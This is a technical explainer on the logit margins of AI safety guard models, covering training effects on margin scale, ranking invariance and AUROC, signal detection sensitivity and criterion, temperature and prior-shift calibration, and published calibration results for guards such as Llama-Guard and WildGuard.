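The proportion of unsafe texts in the training data also affects the logit difference. Suppose two guards are trained on the same kinds of safe and unsafe texts, but unsafe texts make up half of the first guard's training data and a tenth of the second's. By Bayes' rule, the second guard's ideal logit difference (unsafe minus safe) is lower by ln 9, or about 2.2, on every text. This constant offset doesn't reflect any difference in how well the guards distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones.

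### What holds the logits back

Weight decay limits the scale of logit differences by pulling weights towards zero during training. A simple model adds a penalty of λm² / 2, where m is the margin, to the loss on a correctly classified text. The total is lowest at a margin of about 3.4 when λ = 0.01 and about 5.2 when λ = 0.001. In a real network the penalty applies to individual weights, so the relation is less direct. Shrinking everything that enters the final normalisation by the same factor doesn't change h. Only the gains and the output vectors set the scale after that point, and developers often exempt the gains from decay.

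Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct answer below 100%, which makes the ideal logit difference finite. With a smoothing rate of 0.1 spread evenly over two labels, the correct label has a target of 0.95 and the other 0.05, so the ideal difference is ln 19, or 2.9. But a language model's outputs cover its whole vocabulary. If training spreads the same 0.1 over 100,000 tokens, the wrong label's target is 0.000001, and the ideal difference rises to 13.7. A guard with a two-output classification head and a guard that writes label tokens could therefore have very different logit differences even if they were trained with the same smoothing rate.

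In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). If the match is perfect, the student has the same logit differences as the teacher. Developers often soften the teacher's probabilities first by dividing its logits by a temperature. A temperature of 2 reduces a logit difference of 6 to 3. A student that uses the same temperature during training but not afterwards returns to a difference of 6, while a student trained without a temperature keeps the difference of 3. Training on the true labels as well also changes the logit difference. For an unsafe text that the teacher gives a 0.90 probability of being unsafe, averaging the teacher's probability with the true label gives a target of 0.95, which raises the ideal logit difference from 2.2 to 2.9.

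Post-training by reinforcement learning can inflate margins for another reason. In a common set-up, the model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The best trade-off multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and rescales. For a one-word verdict, this gives

new margin = old margin + (reward for "blocked" − reward for "allowed") / β

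Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and 70% of texts that look like the current one are unsafe. The average reward is then 0.7 for blocking and 0.3 for allowing. A well-calibrated guard starts with a margin of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. With β = 0.1, training raises the margin to 0.85 + 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.85 and the probability of "blocked" from 0.70 to 0.992, even though the text is as ambiguous as before. The average reward is highest when the guard always picks the likelier verdict, so only the penalty limits how far the probability moves from 0.70.

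A fixed bonus for blocking in the reward adds an offset to the logit difference, like the one that safety training gave to negative tokens. Models that reason before giving a verdict can also produce very polarised scores.

### Weight size and logit size

People sometimes use the overall size of a network's weights as a stand-in for the size of its logits. Truong separated the two in an experiment on grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later.

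The small networks learned to add two numbers modulo a prime such as 59, which gives 59 possible classes. In the basic version, they fitted the training pairs after 175 steps but needed 3,675 steps to reach 90% accuracy on the other pairs. When Truong held the weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) 15% higher throughout training, the time to 90% rose to 12,600 steps, and the average length of the vector of 59 logits rose from 23.9 to 34.3. The networks multiply several weight matrices together, so modest increases in the weights compound.

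To find out which change caused the delay, Truong kept the weight norm at its raised value and divided the logits by a fixed temperature before calculating the loss. A temperature of 1.5 reduced the length of the logits to 23.1 and the time to 4,700 steps. Interpolating to the original logit length gives about 5,170 steps, so restoring that length removes 83% of the extra delay. With 97 as the prime, the figure was 89%. The temperature hardly affected how soon the networks fitted their training data, so it wasn't simply speeding up all learning.

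Truong also tried twelve combinations of weight norm and temperature for each prime. Logit length alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to 90%, and including the weight norm added only one or two percentage points. This result is a correlation, because Truong measured the logits at the moment of success, so the evidence for causation has to come from the temperature experiment.

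The grokking experiment is useful for comparing margins because it shows that networks with the same design and task can reach the same accuracy with output scales that differ by about a factor of two. For the prime 59, all twelve combinations reached 90% accuracy in all 12 of their runs, but the average length of the logits at that point ranged from 16.4 to 34.3.

The choice of loss made an even larger difference. Truong also trained networks to minimise squared error, which pulls the logits towards fixed target values. With the same prime and the standard settings, these networks' logits had an average length of 0.95, compared with 23.9 under cross-entropy.

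These networks were far simpler than a guard model and had no final normalisation, so any weight matrix could raise the logits. A small transformer without normalisation layers showed an effect in the same direction, but its logits were erratic, and in one setting the length of its logit vector grew to more than 1,000 after it had learned the task. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to large language models.

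### The spread of logits across the vocabulary

Narashiman and colleagues measured output scale in ten pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They ran the models on ten books, sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest, and fitted the formula

logit at rank r ≈ μ − α · ln r

where μ is the starting height and α is the slope. Dividing all logits by a temperature of 2 would halve α, so the slope works as a measure of scale that doesn't require choosing any labels.

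Over the 2,000 highest-ranked tokens, the average slope ranged from 1.41 for one of the GPT-2 models to 1.70 for Pythia-1B. A straight line fit very well, but it fits sorted random numbers from a normal distribution almost as well, so the slope is more informative than the quality of the fit. The two Pythia models have public checkpoints from during training, and their slope over the top 500 tokens rose from about 0.2 at initialisation to about 1.6 at the end. This increase corresponds to the logit difference between the first and hundredth tokens growing from 0.9 to 7.4.

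Most of this growth came early in training. In Pythia-410M, the slope reached 1.13 by step 512 and 1.49 by step 8,000 of 143,000, then rose only to 1.57. This is consistent with the earlier point that ambiguity in ordinary text gives the logits a finite target.

The study doesn't show a model's margin between "unsafe" and "safe", because sorting discards the tokens' identities. With a slope of 1.6, the margin would be about 1.1 if the two labels were at ranks 1 and 2, and about 11 if they were at ranks 1 and 1,000. The slope also varies by context and tends to be steeper where the model's predictions are less spread out, although the correlation is modest (−0.33).

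Between labels at ranks 1 and 100, slopes of 1.41 and 1.70 give margins of 6.5 and 7.8, a difference of only about 20%. If guards' margins differ by a factor of five, fine-tuning and the ranks of the label tokens are therefore more likely to be the main causes than the general scale left by pretraining. This is an inference from measurements of pretrained models with at most 3 billion parameters on text from novels, and confirming it would require repeating the measurements on guards.

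### Four kinds of change

The table groups the causes by how they change a margin when everything else stays the same. Only the last two kinds can change the ranking of inputs. In practice, two guard models usually differ in several of these ways, and also in what they have learned about harmful text.

| Kind of change | Effect on the margin | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant factor | Multiplies every margin by the same positive number | Longer output vectors; a uniform change in the gains; a fixed multiplier; temperature; approximately, longer training on separable data or weaker weight decay |
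| Offset | Adds the same amount to every margin | Output bias; the constants added by LayerNorm; the share of unsafe texts in training; a fixed reward for one verdict |
| Factor that varies by input | Multiplies each margin by its own positive number | Division by the root mean square in the final normalisation; entropy neurons |
| Nonlinear change | Stretches or compresses some margins more than others | Soft-capping; the finite targets set by label smoothing; rewards for correct verdicts |

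## Can two models with different margins separate the classes equally well?

Yes. If one guard's margins are always four times another's, both guards put any set of texts in the same order, so they separate unsafe texts from harmless ones equally well. Adding an offset to the margins also preserves the order, as does any other transformation that gives larger margins larger scores. But an offset changes the decisions at a fixed threshold, which can make two equally good guards look very different.

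### Counting pairs

Suppose we have seven texts, three of which should be blocked. The table lists each text's margin and two transformations of it: a quarter of the margin plus 1, and the renormalised probability q.

| Text | Deserves blocking? | Margin m | m / 4 + 1 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 6 | 2.5 | 0.998 |
| 2 | No | 3 | 1.75 | 0.953 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 1.5 | 0.881 |
| 4 | Yes | −1 | 0.75 | 0.269 |
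| 5 | No | −2 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| 6 | No | −4 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 7 | No | −5 | −0.25 | 0.007 |

Each text that deserves blocking can be paired with each harmless text, which gives 12 pairs. Of these, 10 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 10 / 12 = 0.833. The two exceptions are text 2 paired with text 3 and text 2 paired with text 4, because texts 3 and 4 both score lower than text 2. The other two columns give the same 10 pairs because the texts are in the same order in all three.

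The threshold has to be transformed in the same way as the scores. A threshold of 0 on the original margins blocks texts 1, 2 and 3, so recall is 0.67 and the false-positive rate is 0.25. The equivalent threshold is 0 / 4 + 1 = 1 on the rescaled margins and 0.5 on q. Keeping the threshold at 0 on the rescaled margins would block texts 1 to 5, which gives a different point on the same ROC curve, with a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.5.

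### The general proof

Let g be a strictly increasing function, meaning that g(s) > g(t) whenever s > t. Examples include multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant, and converting m to q.

AUROC depends only on which text in each pair scores higher, or whether they tie. Applying g keeps the larger score larger and equal scores equal, so the AUROC stays the same.

The whole ROC curve stays the same too. A margin m is above a threshold t exactly when g(m) is above g(t), so both thresholds block the same texts and give the same recall and false-positive rate. Every point on the old curve is therefore on the new one. Conversely, if a text's transformed score is above some threshold u, so is the score of every text with a larger margin. Some threshold on the original margins therefore blocks the same texts as u, so every point on the new curve is also on the old one.

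The function has to be *strictly* increasing. If software replaced every margin above 3 with 3, texts 1 and 2 would tie, and the AUROC would fall to 9.5 / 12 = 0.79. A strictly decreasing function reverses the ranking. Someone who mistakenly subtracts the "blocked" logit from the "allowed" logit but still treats high scores as unsafe would get an AUROC of 0.167 for the same guard.

Medical statisticians use the same result for blood tests and other measurements with arbitrary units, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* lists it among the useful properties of the ROC curve. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC for a similar reason in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They studied models that output their confidence as a number. These numbers are often on the wrong scale, even when correct answers tend to get higher ones.

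### Three guards with normal scores

Suppose three guards' margins follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each class. The standard deviation measures how widely the margins spread around their mean.

| Guard | Mean, unsafe texts | Mean, harmless texts | Standard deviation in each class | Average size of margin, ignoring sign | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −8 | 8 | 9.3 | 0.921 |
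| B | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.921 |
| C | 8 | −8 | 16 | 14.3 | 0.760 |

To find the AUROC, draw one unsafe and one harmless text at random and subtract the harmless text's margin from the unsafe text's. The result also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the difference between the two class means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two class variances. AUROC is the probability that this result is above zero, which is

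AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for unsafe texts, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for harmless texts, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) gives the same formula for medical tests.

For A, 16 / √(64 + 64) = 1.414, and for B, 4 / √(4 + 4) = 1.414, so both give Φ(1.414) = 0.921. For C, 16 / √(256 + 256) = 0.707, which gives 0.760. Guard C has the largest average margin but the worst separation, while B has the smallest average margin and separates the classes as well as A. The average margin alone does not measure separation, which depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread.

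A and B also have the same ROC curve. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the recall at any false-positive rate t for normal scores:

recall = Φ( a + b · Φ⁻¹(t) ), where a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ₁ and b = σ₀ / σ₁

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, turns a share back into a position on the bell curve. All three models have b = 1, but a is 2 for A and B and 1 for C. At a false-positive rate of 0.05, A and B catch 64% of unsafe texts and C catches 26%. This rate requires a threshold of 5.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 18.3 for C, so no single threshold would suit all three.

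A and B can have the same curve and still make different mistakes. They would make the same mistakes if B's margin on every text were a quarter of A's. But the formulas use only the means and spreads, and two guards could match on those while one makes more errors on slang and the other on chemistry.

The formulas also apply to scores that aren't normal if a strictly increasing function would make both classes' scores normal. Applying the function doesn't change the ROC curve, so one can use the means and standard deviations of the transformed scores.

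### Adding an offset

Adding 3 to every margin of guard B moves the class means to 5 and 1 but leaves the standard deviations at 2 and the AUROC at Φ(4 / √8) = 0.921. At a threshold of 0, however, recall rises from 0.84 to 0.99 and the false-positive rate rises from 0.16 to 0.69, so the guard now blocks more than two thirds of harmless texts. Moving the threshold to 3 restores the original results exactly.

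Whether the offset seems to help depends on the test set. On a set where 90% of texts are unsafe, the offset raises accuracy at a threshold of 0 from 84% to 93%. On a balanced set, accuracy falls to 65%, and on a set with 10% unsafe texts it falls to 38%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tests a model's ratings of damaged buildings, warns of the same effect. If a benchmark contains many unsafe buildings, a model that calls buildings unsafe more readily can have higher recall and accuracy even if it is no better, or is worse, at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

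### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, distinguishes a classifier's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the classifier's scores separate the classes, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs to classify an input as positive.

If scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, one can calculate both quantities from the recall H and the false-positive rate F at a single threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, where z is another name for Φ⁻¹:

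d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · ( z(H) + z(F) )

The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. The criterion c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those means, in the same unit. A negative c means the guard blocks readily. At a threshold of 0, all three guards have c = 0, while d′ is 2 for A and B and 1 for C. With the offset of 3, B still has d′ = 2, but its c is −1.5, because 3 is 1.5 of its standard deviations.

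The same model also predicts the two rates from d′ and c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the equations H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) for people judging whether they have seen an item before. For B with the offset, the equations give H = Φ(2.5) = 0.99 and F = Φ(0.5) = 0.69, as above.

Dong and colleagues applied the distinction to models that must decide whether to act, for instance by calling a software tool. They compared models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models need opposite corrections, which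 can't be seen from balanced accuracy alone.

One test describes the same tool in different situations. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. A model whose output doesn't depend on the state of the room has the same logit difference between "Yes" and "No" for both. A model that is merely biased toward "Yes" may answer "Yes" for both but still have a larger margin for the dry room. Moving the threshold could fix only the second model.

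Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which have the same number of parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 on an evidence scale from −3 to 3. One tended not to act and the other acted too readily, so a threshold chosen for one release may not suit another.

Dong and colleagues also reversed the question for 16 models, so that answering "No" meant acting. This let them separate a reluctance to act from a preference for the word "No". In three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference for the word accounted for most of the apparent caution. The other twelve were still cautious after accounting for this preference. In a guard model, either effect would add an offset to the logit difference, which would not change how texts are ranked if it were the same for every text.

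Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, made a stronger claim about prompts: "prompting moves the criterion, not the resolution". They asked models to choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. They controlled each answer's quality by varying how many checklist items it covered. They then gave one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, a stricter prompt that told it to declare a tie if the answers differed only in features such as wording or style.

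Before the change, the judge preferred one of two equally good answers in 25.8% of comparisons, and afterwards it never did. But it also picked an answer that covered one more item only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and all the cases it no longer got right became ties. When the difference was five items, it still picked the better answer every time.

This looks like a shift in the criterion, but two operating points aren't enough to show that sensitivity stayed the same. If we treat any stated preference as a positive verdict, the formula gives d′ = z(0.94) − z(0.258) = 2.20 before the change. With the same d′ and a success rate of 50%, the judge should prefer one of two equal answers in about 1.4% of comparisons, or fewer than 2 of the 120 that Usami and colleagues ran. They observed none, which is consistent with either the same sensitivity or a somewhat higher one. The stricter prompt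 also specified which differences to ignore, so it could have made the judge better at telling answers apart as well as more cautious. Usami and colleagues did not fit a full signal detection model.

The assumption of equal spread can also fail. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested how well three models' scores for their own answers to factual questions separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores for right answers were more spread out than the scores for wrong answers in all 42 conditions.

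If the two classes' margins have unequal spreads, moving the threshold alone can change d′. Suppose a guard's margins have a standard deviation of 2 on unsafe texts and 1.2 on harmless ones, and the means are 3.3 apart. Then d′ is 2.05 at a false-positive rate of 0.16 and 2.58 at a false-positive rate of 0.01. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold because it uses all the scores, but when spreads are unequal, two guards with equal AUROCs can have different ROC curves and different recall at a strict threshold.

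### When the ranking can change

The proof requires applying the same function to every text. A scaling factor that varies by input, as the final normalisation can produce, may reverse the ranking. For example, if two texts have margins of 4 and 3 and the network scales them by 0.5 and 1, they become 2 and 3.

Multiplying a margin by a positive factor can't change its sign, so verdicts at a threshold of 0 stay the same, but the AUROC can change a great deal. In the set of seven texts above, seven of the 12 pairs have margins on opposite sides of zero, so no positive factors can reorder them. Six of those pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order. The order of the other five depends on the factors, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 6 / 12 = 0.50 to 11 / 12 = 0.92 with the same verdicts.

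Offsets that vary by input cause a similar problem. Suppose guard B separates the classes equally well in two languages, but its margins are all 3 higher in one of them. Its AUROC is 0.921 within each language. On a test set that mixes the two equally, its AUROC falls to 0.869, because a harmless text in the language with the offset often scores higher than an unsafe text in the other. Subtracting 3 from that language's margins would bring the AUROC back to 0.921. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with blank responses, a guard's output depended on the user's prompt, which suggests that such offsets occur in practice.

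Scale also matters when two scores are averaged. Del and colleagues averaged a model's stated confidence with the share of its repeated answers that agreed. With two answers per maths question, the average had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for stated confidence alone and 0.71 for agreement alone. Scaling up one signal before averaging would leave its AUROC unchanged but give it more weight, which could change the combined ranking.

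Raising a model's sampling temperature while it writes is different from dividing its finished margins by T. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and the set of questions. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable, and on one set of trivia questions the accuracy of the base Llama 3 8B fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The higher temperature had changed the answers themselves, so there was no fixed set of scores for the proof to apply to. Sampling temperature can also change the margins of a guard that writes its reasoning before the label, but not those of a guard that writes the label first.

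### More than two classes

With more than two classes, even dividing all the logits by the same temperature can change which inputs get the highest confidence. A common measure of confidence is the difference between the two highest softmax probabilities. Consider two pictures and ten classes:

- Picture 1 has a logit of 3 for its top class and 0 for each of the other nine.
- Picture 2 has a logit of 2 for its top class, 0 for the runner-up and −3 for each of the other eight.

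At T = 1, the confidence is 0.66 for picture 1 and 0.73 for picture 2. Picture 1 has the larger gap between its top two logits, but its other nine classes together have 31% of the probability. At T = 15, all ten classes have similar probabilities in both pictures, so the gap between the top two logits matters more. The order then reverses, with a confidence of 0.022 for picture 1 and 0.016 for picture 2.

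Cacioli's *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) measured the effect in predictive-coding networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes. The layers of these networks predict one another's activity and adjust it to reduce the errors. Cacioli compared two measures of confidence by how well each separated the networks' correct classifications from their mistakes. One was the softmax difference just described. The other, an energy probe, fixed each class in turn as the answer, recorded the total prediction error, and took the gap between the two lowest totals.

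In ten networks trained with cross-entropy, the softmax measure had an average AUROC of 0.841 and the energy probe had 0.761. These networks' logits were about 15 times as large as those of similar networks trained with squared error. Cacioli therefore divided the logits by about 15, without retraining, and the softmax AUROC fell to 0.789, which closed about 66% of the gap between the two measures. Dividing by 30 instead lowered the softmax AUROC only to 0.784, so part of the softmax measure's advantage over the energy probe didn't depend on scale.

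Cacioli added this test after seeing the main results and treats the 66% as a description rather than a strict separation of causes. The networks also had only about 2 million parameters. But the drop from 0.841 to 0.789 happened without any change in what the networks had learned, which shows that temperature alone can alter a ranking of softmax confidence.

Temperature can't reorder a two-label guard's outputs, either by score or by confidence in the winning label, because there is no third class to take a varying share of the probability. The score is q = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T)), which rises with m at any fixed positive T, and the confidence in the winning label rises with |m|.

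The exemption covers only the two renormalised labels. The probability of "unsafe" within the whole vocabulary depends on thousands of other tokens, so temperature can reorder texts by that probability just as it reordered the pictures. Summing several spellings of a label can cause the same problem. Suppose "safe" has a logit of 0 for two texts. The spellings "Unsafe" and "unsafe" both have a logit of 2 for the first text, and logits of −4 and 2.6 for the second. The combined margins are 2.69 and 2.60 at T = 1, but 4.69 and 5.20 at T = 0.5 if the logits are divided by T before the spellings are combined. Combining the spellings first and then dividing the margin by T keeps the order.

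## Does a larger margin mean the verdict is more likely to be right?

Within one model, a larger margin often means the verdict is more likely to be right, but the same margin can correspond to very different probabilities in two models. Guards A and B from the previous section have class means of ±8 and ±2 and standard deviations of 8 and 2. If half of all texts should be blocked, a margin of 8 from A and a margin of 2 from B both mean an 88% chance that the text should be blocked. The usual formula, q = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), correctly gives 0.88 for B but gives 0.9997 for A, which is too high.

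The 88% comes from comparing how common a margin is among unsafe texts with how common it is among harmless ones. If the scores are normal with the same standard deviation σ in both classes, the logarithm of that ratio is

(μ₁ − μ₀) · (m − (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2) / σ²

The log odds are 16m / 64, or m / 4, for A and 4m / 4, or m, for B. A margin of 8 from A and a margin of 2 from B therefore both give log odds of 2, or odds of 7.4 to 1. For guard C, with means of ±8 and a standard deviation of 16, the log odds are m / 16, so a margin of 8 means only a 62% chance that the verdict is right.

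Dividing A's margins by a temperature of 4 therefore makes its probabilities correct. C needs a temperature of 16, and B needs no change.

Even within one model, a larger margin does not always mean the verdict is more likely to be right. Suppose the margins of harmless texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, while the margins of unsafe texts have a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 2. With equal numbers of each, a text with a margin of −1.9 has a 7% chance of being unsafe, but a text with a margin of −4 has a 17% chance. This happens because harmless texts almost never score as low as −4, while unsafe scores are spread widely enough that a few unsafe texts do. Attacks written to look innocent could produce a pattern like this in a real guard.

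### Fitting a temperature

Nobody knows a real guard's class means exactly, so developers fit T to labelled texts from outside the training data. They choose the T that minimises log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label after dividing the margins by T. This is the cross-entropy loss used in training, but here only T is adjusted.

Suppose guard A gives 100 texts margins of 8 or −8, and 88 of the verdicts are right. At T = 1 the average log loss is 0.96, almost all of it from the 12 mistakes, which each have a loss of 8. The average falls to 0.50 at T = 2 and 0.37 at T = 4, then rises to 0.43 at T = 8. The best T is about 4, where the confidence of each verdict is 0.88.

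*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of 1 / T, with a single minimum if the guard makes at least one mistake on the labelled texts. This makes the search easy. At the minimum, the observed log loss equals the average loss expected if the guard's probabilities were true.

If the guard makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted probabilities all become 0 or 1. This can easily happen by chance with a small set. For example, a guard with a 2% error rate gets 50 texts in a row right 36% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the fit can't increase confidence, or adding a small penalty to the loss.

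They also discuss why the model needs temperature scaling when training already minimised the same loss. The classical explanation is that a large network overfits its training texts, while a single temperature can barely overfit. But they cite theoretical work in which calibration sometimes improves and sometimes worsens as models grow, so overfitting may not be the whole explanation.

Temperature scaling only rescales margins, so it can't remove an offset. The later section on putting different models' scores on one scale covers mappings that fit both an offset and a scale factor.

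### Prior odds plus evidence

A calibrated margin has two parts. Bayes' rule says that

log-odds of "unsafe" = ln( share of unsafe texts / share of harmless texts ) + ln( how common this margin is among unsafe texts / how common it is among harmless texts )

The first term is the prior log-odds, which depends only on the mix of unsafe and harmless texts, and the second is the evidence from this text. In a balanced dataset the prior term is ln 1 = 0, so a calibrated margin of 3 comes entirely from the evidence. Such a margin is 20.1 times as common among unsafe texts as among harmless ones.

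Now suppose we use the guard on a service where 1% of inputs should be blocked. The prior log-odds is ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.6, so the log-odds that the text is unsafe becomes 3 − 4.6 = −1.6. The probability that it is unsafe falls from 0.95 to 0.17.

Counting texts gives the same answer. A million inputs contain 10,000 unsafe texts and 990,000 harmless ones. If 201 of the unsafe texts (2.01%) have a margin of about 3, then so do 990 of the harmless ones (0.1%). Of the 1,191 texts with this margin, 201, or 17%, are unsafe.

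If the share of unsafe texts changes from π to π′, the general correction is

new margin = m + ln( π′ / (1 − π′) ) − ln( π / (1 − π) )

Adjusting for the prevalence of unsafe inputs, π′, adds the same offset to every margin, so it doesn't change the ranking. The result is sensitive to the estimate of π′, which may be rough when unsafe inputs are rare. At a margin of 3, the probability that an input is unsafe is 0.09 if the prevalence is 0.5% and 0.29 if it is 2%.

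The division by temperature has to come before the subtraction. If guard A gives a margin of 12, dividing by 4 gives 3, and subtracting 4.6 gives the correct −1.6. Subtracting 4.6 first and then dividing by 4 would give 1.9, or a probability of 0.86.

The correction also assumes that only the mix has changed. If the new service's unsafe inputs are a different kind, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety rules) instead of plain requests, their margins will have a different distribution and the evidence term will be wrong too.

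### Nine guards in 2024

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets. The six that could classify prompts had average ECEs from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama-Guard. All nine could classify responses, with average ECEs from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier. On prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of user requests and chatbot answers, most confidence scores from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard were above 90%.

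The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation, which has 1,680 prompts, 31% of them unsafe. Differences in prevalence alone could cause some of this variation. Unsafe prompts make up 13% of ToxicChat and 65% of the Aegis test set, so the prior log-odds differ by 2.5. A guard perfectly calibrated on ToxicChat would need an offset of 2.5 on Aegis, even if both datasets defined harm the same way.

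On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it measures the quality of the decisions at one threshold. Liu and colleagues take these figures as a warning that a guard can make excellent decisions and still have unreliable confidence.

An F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% are hard to reconcile with overconfidence, though. That F1 implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, whatever the mix of texts. Overconfidence can't add more than the error rate to the ECE, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points would have to come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. That would be odd for a guard whose confidences are mostly above 90% elsewhere. The ECE may well be accurate, but this example is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the ECE alone suggests.

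The next table gives the average ECE, in percent, before and after temperature scaling (T), contextual calibration (CC) and batch calibration (BC). CC subtracts the margin on a blank input, and BC estimates the offset from a batch of unlabelled texts.

| Guard | Prompts | T | CC | BC | Responses | T | CC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
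| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
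| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards on responses, but never by more than 3.3 points. Contextual calibration did worse on responses than on prompts, helping only two guards. Batch calibration made every guard worse on prompts. No method brought any guard's average below 10%.

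The temperature scaling results partly reflect the choice of dataset used to fit the temperature. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest and used that value for every dataset. XSTest is also one of the seven prompt datasets in the average, and Llama-Guard's ECE on it fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Its average ECE on the other six fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

Fitting T on data like the test data worked much better. Fitting it on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training set lowered Llama-Guard's ECE on that benchmark's prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only to 26.0%. For Llama-Guard3's verdicts on responses, the XSTest temperature raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the temperature fitted on matching data lowered it to 8.6%. So even a modest number of relevant labels can be worth collecting, although a sizeable error remained.

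Contextual calibration looked best on jailbreak prompts, where it lowered the mean ECE of the six guards from 50.8% to 43.9%, compared with 49.1% for temperature scaling. But these prompts are attacks, so almost any method that raises the probability of "unsafe" will do well on them. Contextual calibration lowers that probability for Aegis-Guard-D, which leans towards "unsafe" on a blank input, and that guard's ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

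### Newer guards

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, a guard that estimates the evidence term directly. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks. The guard hides 15% of the tokens in a text and measures how probable the hidden tokens are given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe". The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, scaled up to the length of the whole text and averaged over three random choices of hidden tokens.

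For example, suppose a text has 20 tokens and the guard hides 3 of them. If their total log-probability is −6.00 given "unsafe" and −6.45 given "safe", the difference is 0.45, and multiplying by 20 / 3 gives a score of 3. With equal priors, a score of 3 means a 0.95 probability that the text is unsafe. For a service where 1% of inputs are unsafe, one would subtract 4.6 from the score, as before. However, the score only estimates the true evidence, and training also adjusts it with cross-entropy on labelled texts.

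The table compares LLaDA-Guard with some of the 12 other guards in the study. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above harmless ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a harmless one. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

| Guard | AUPRC (%) | F1 (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score | Log loss |
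|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
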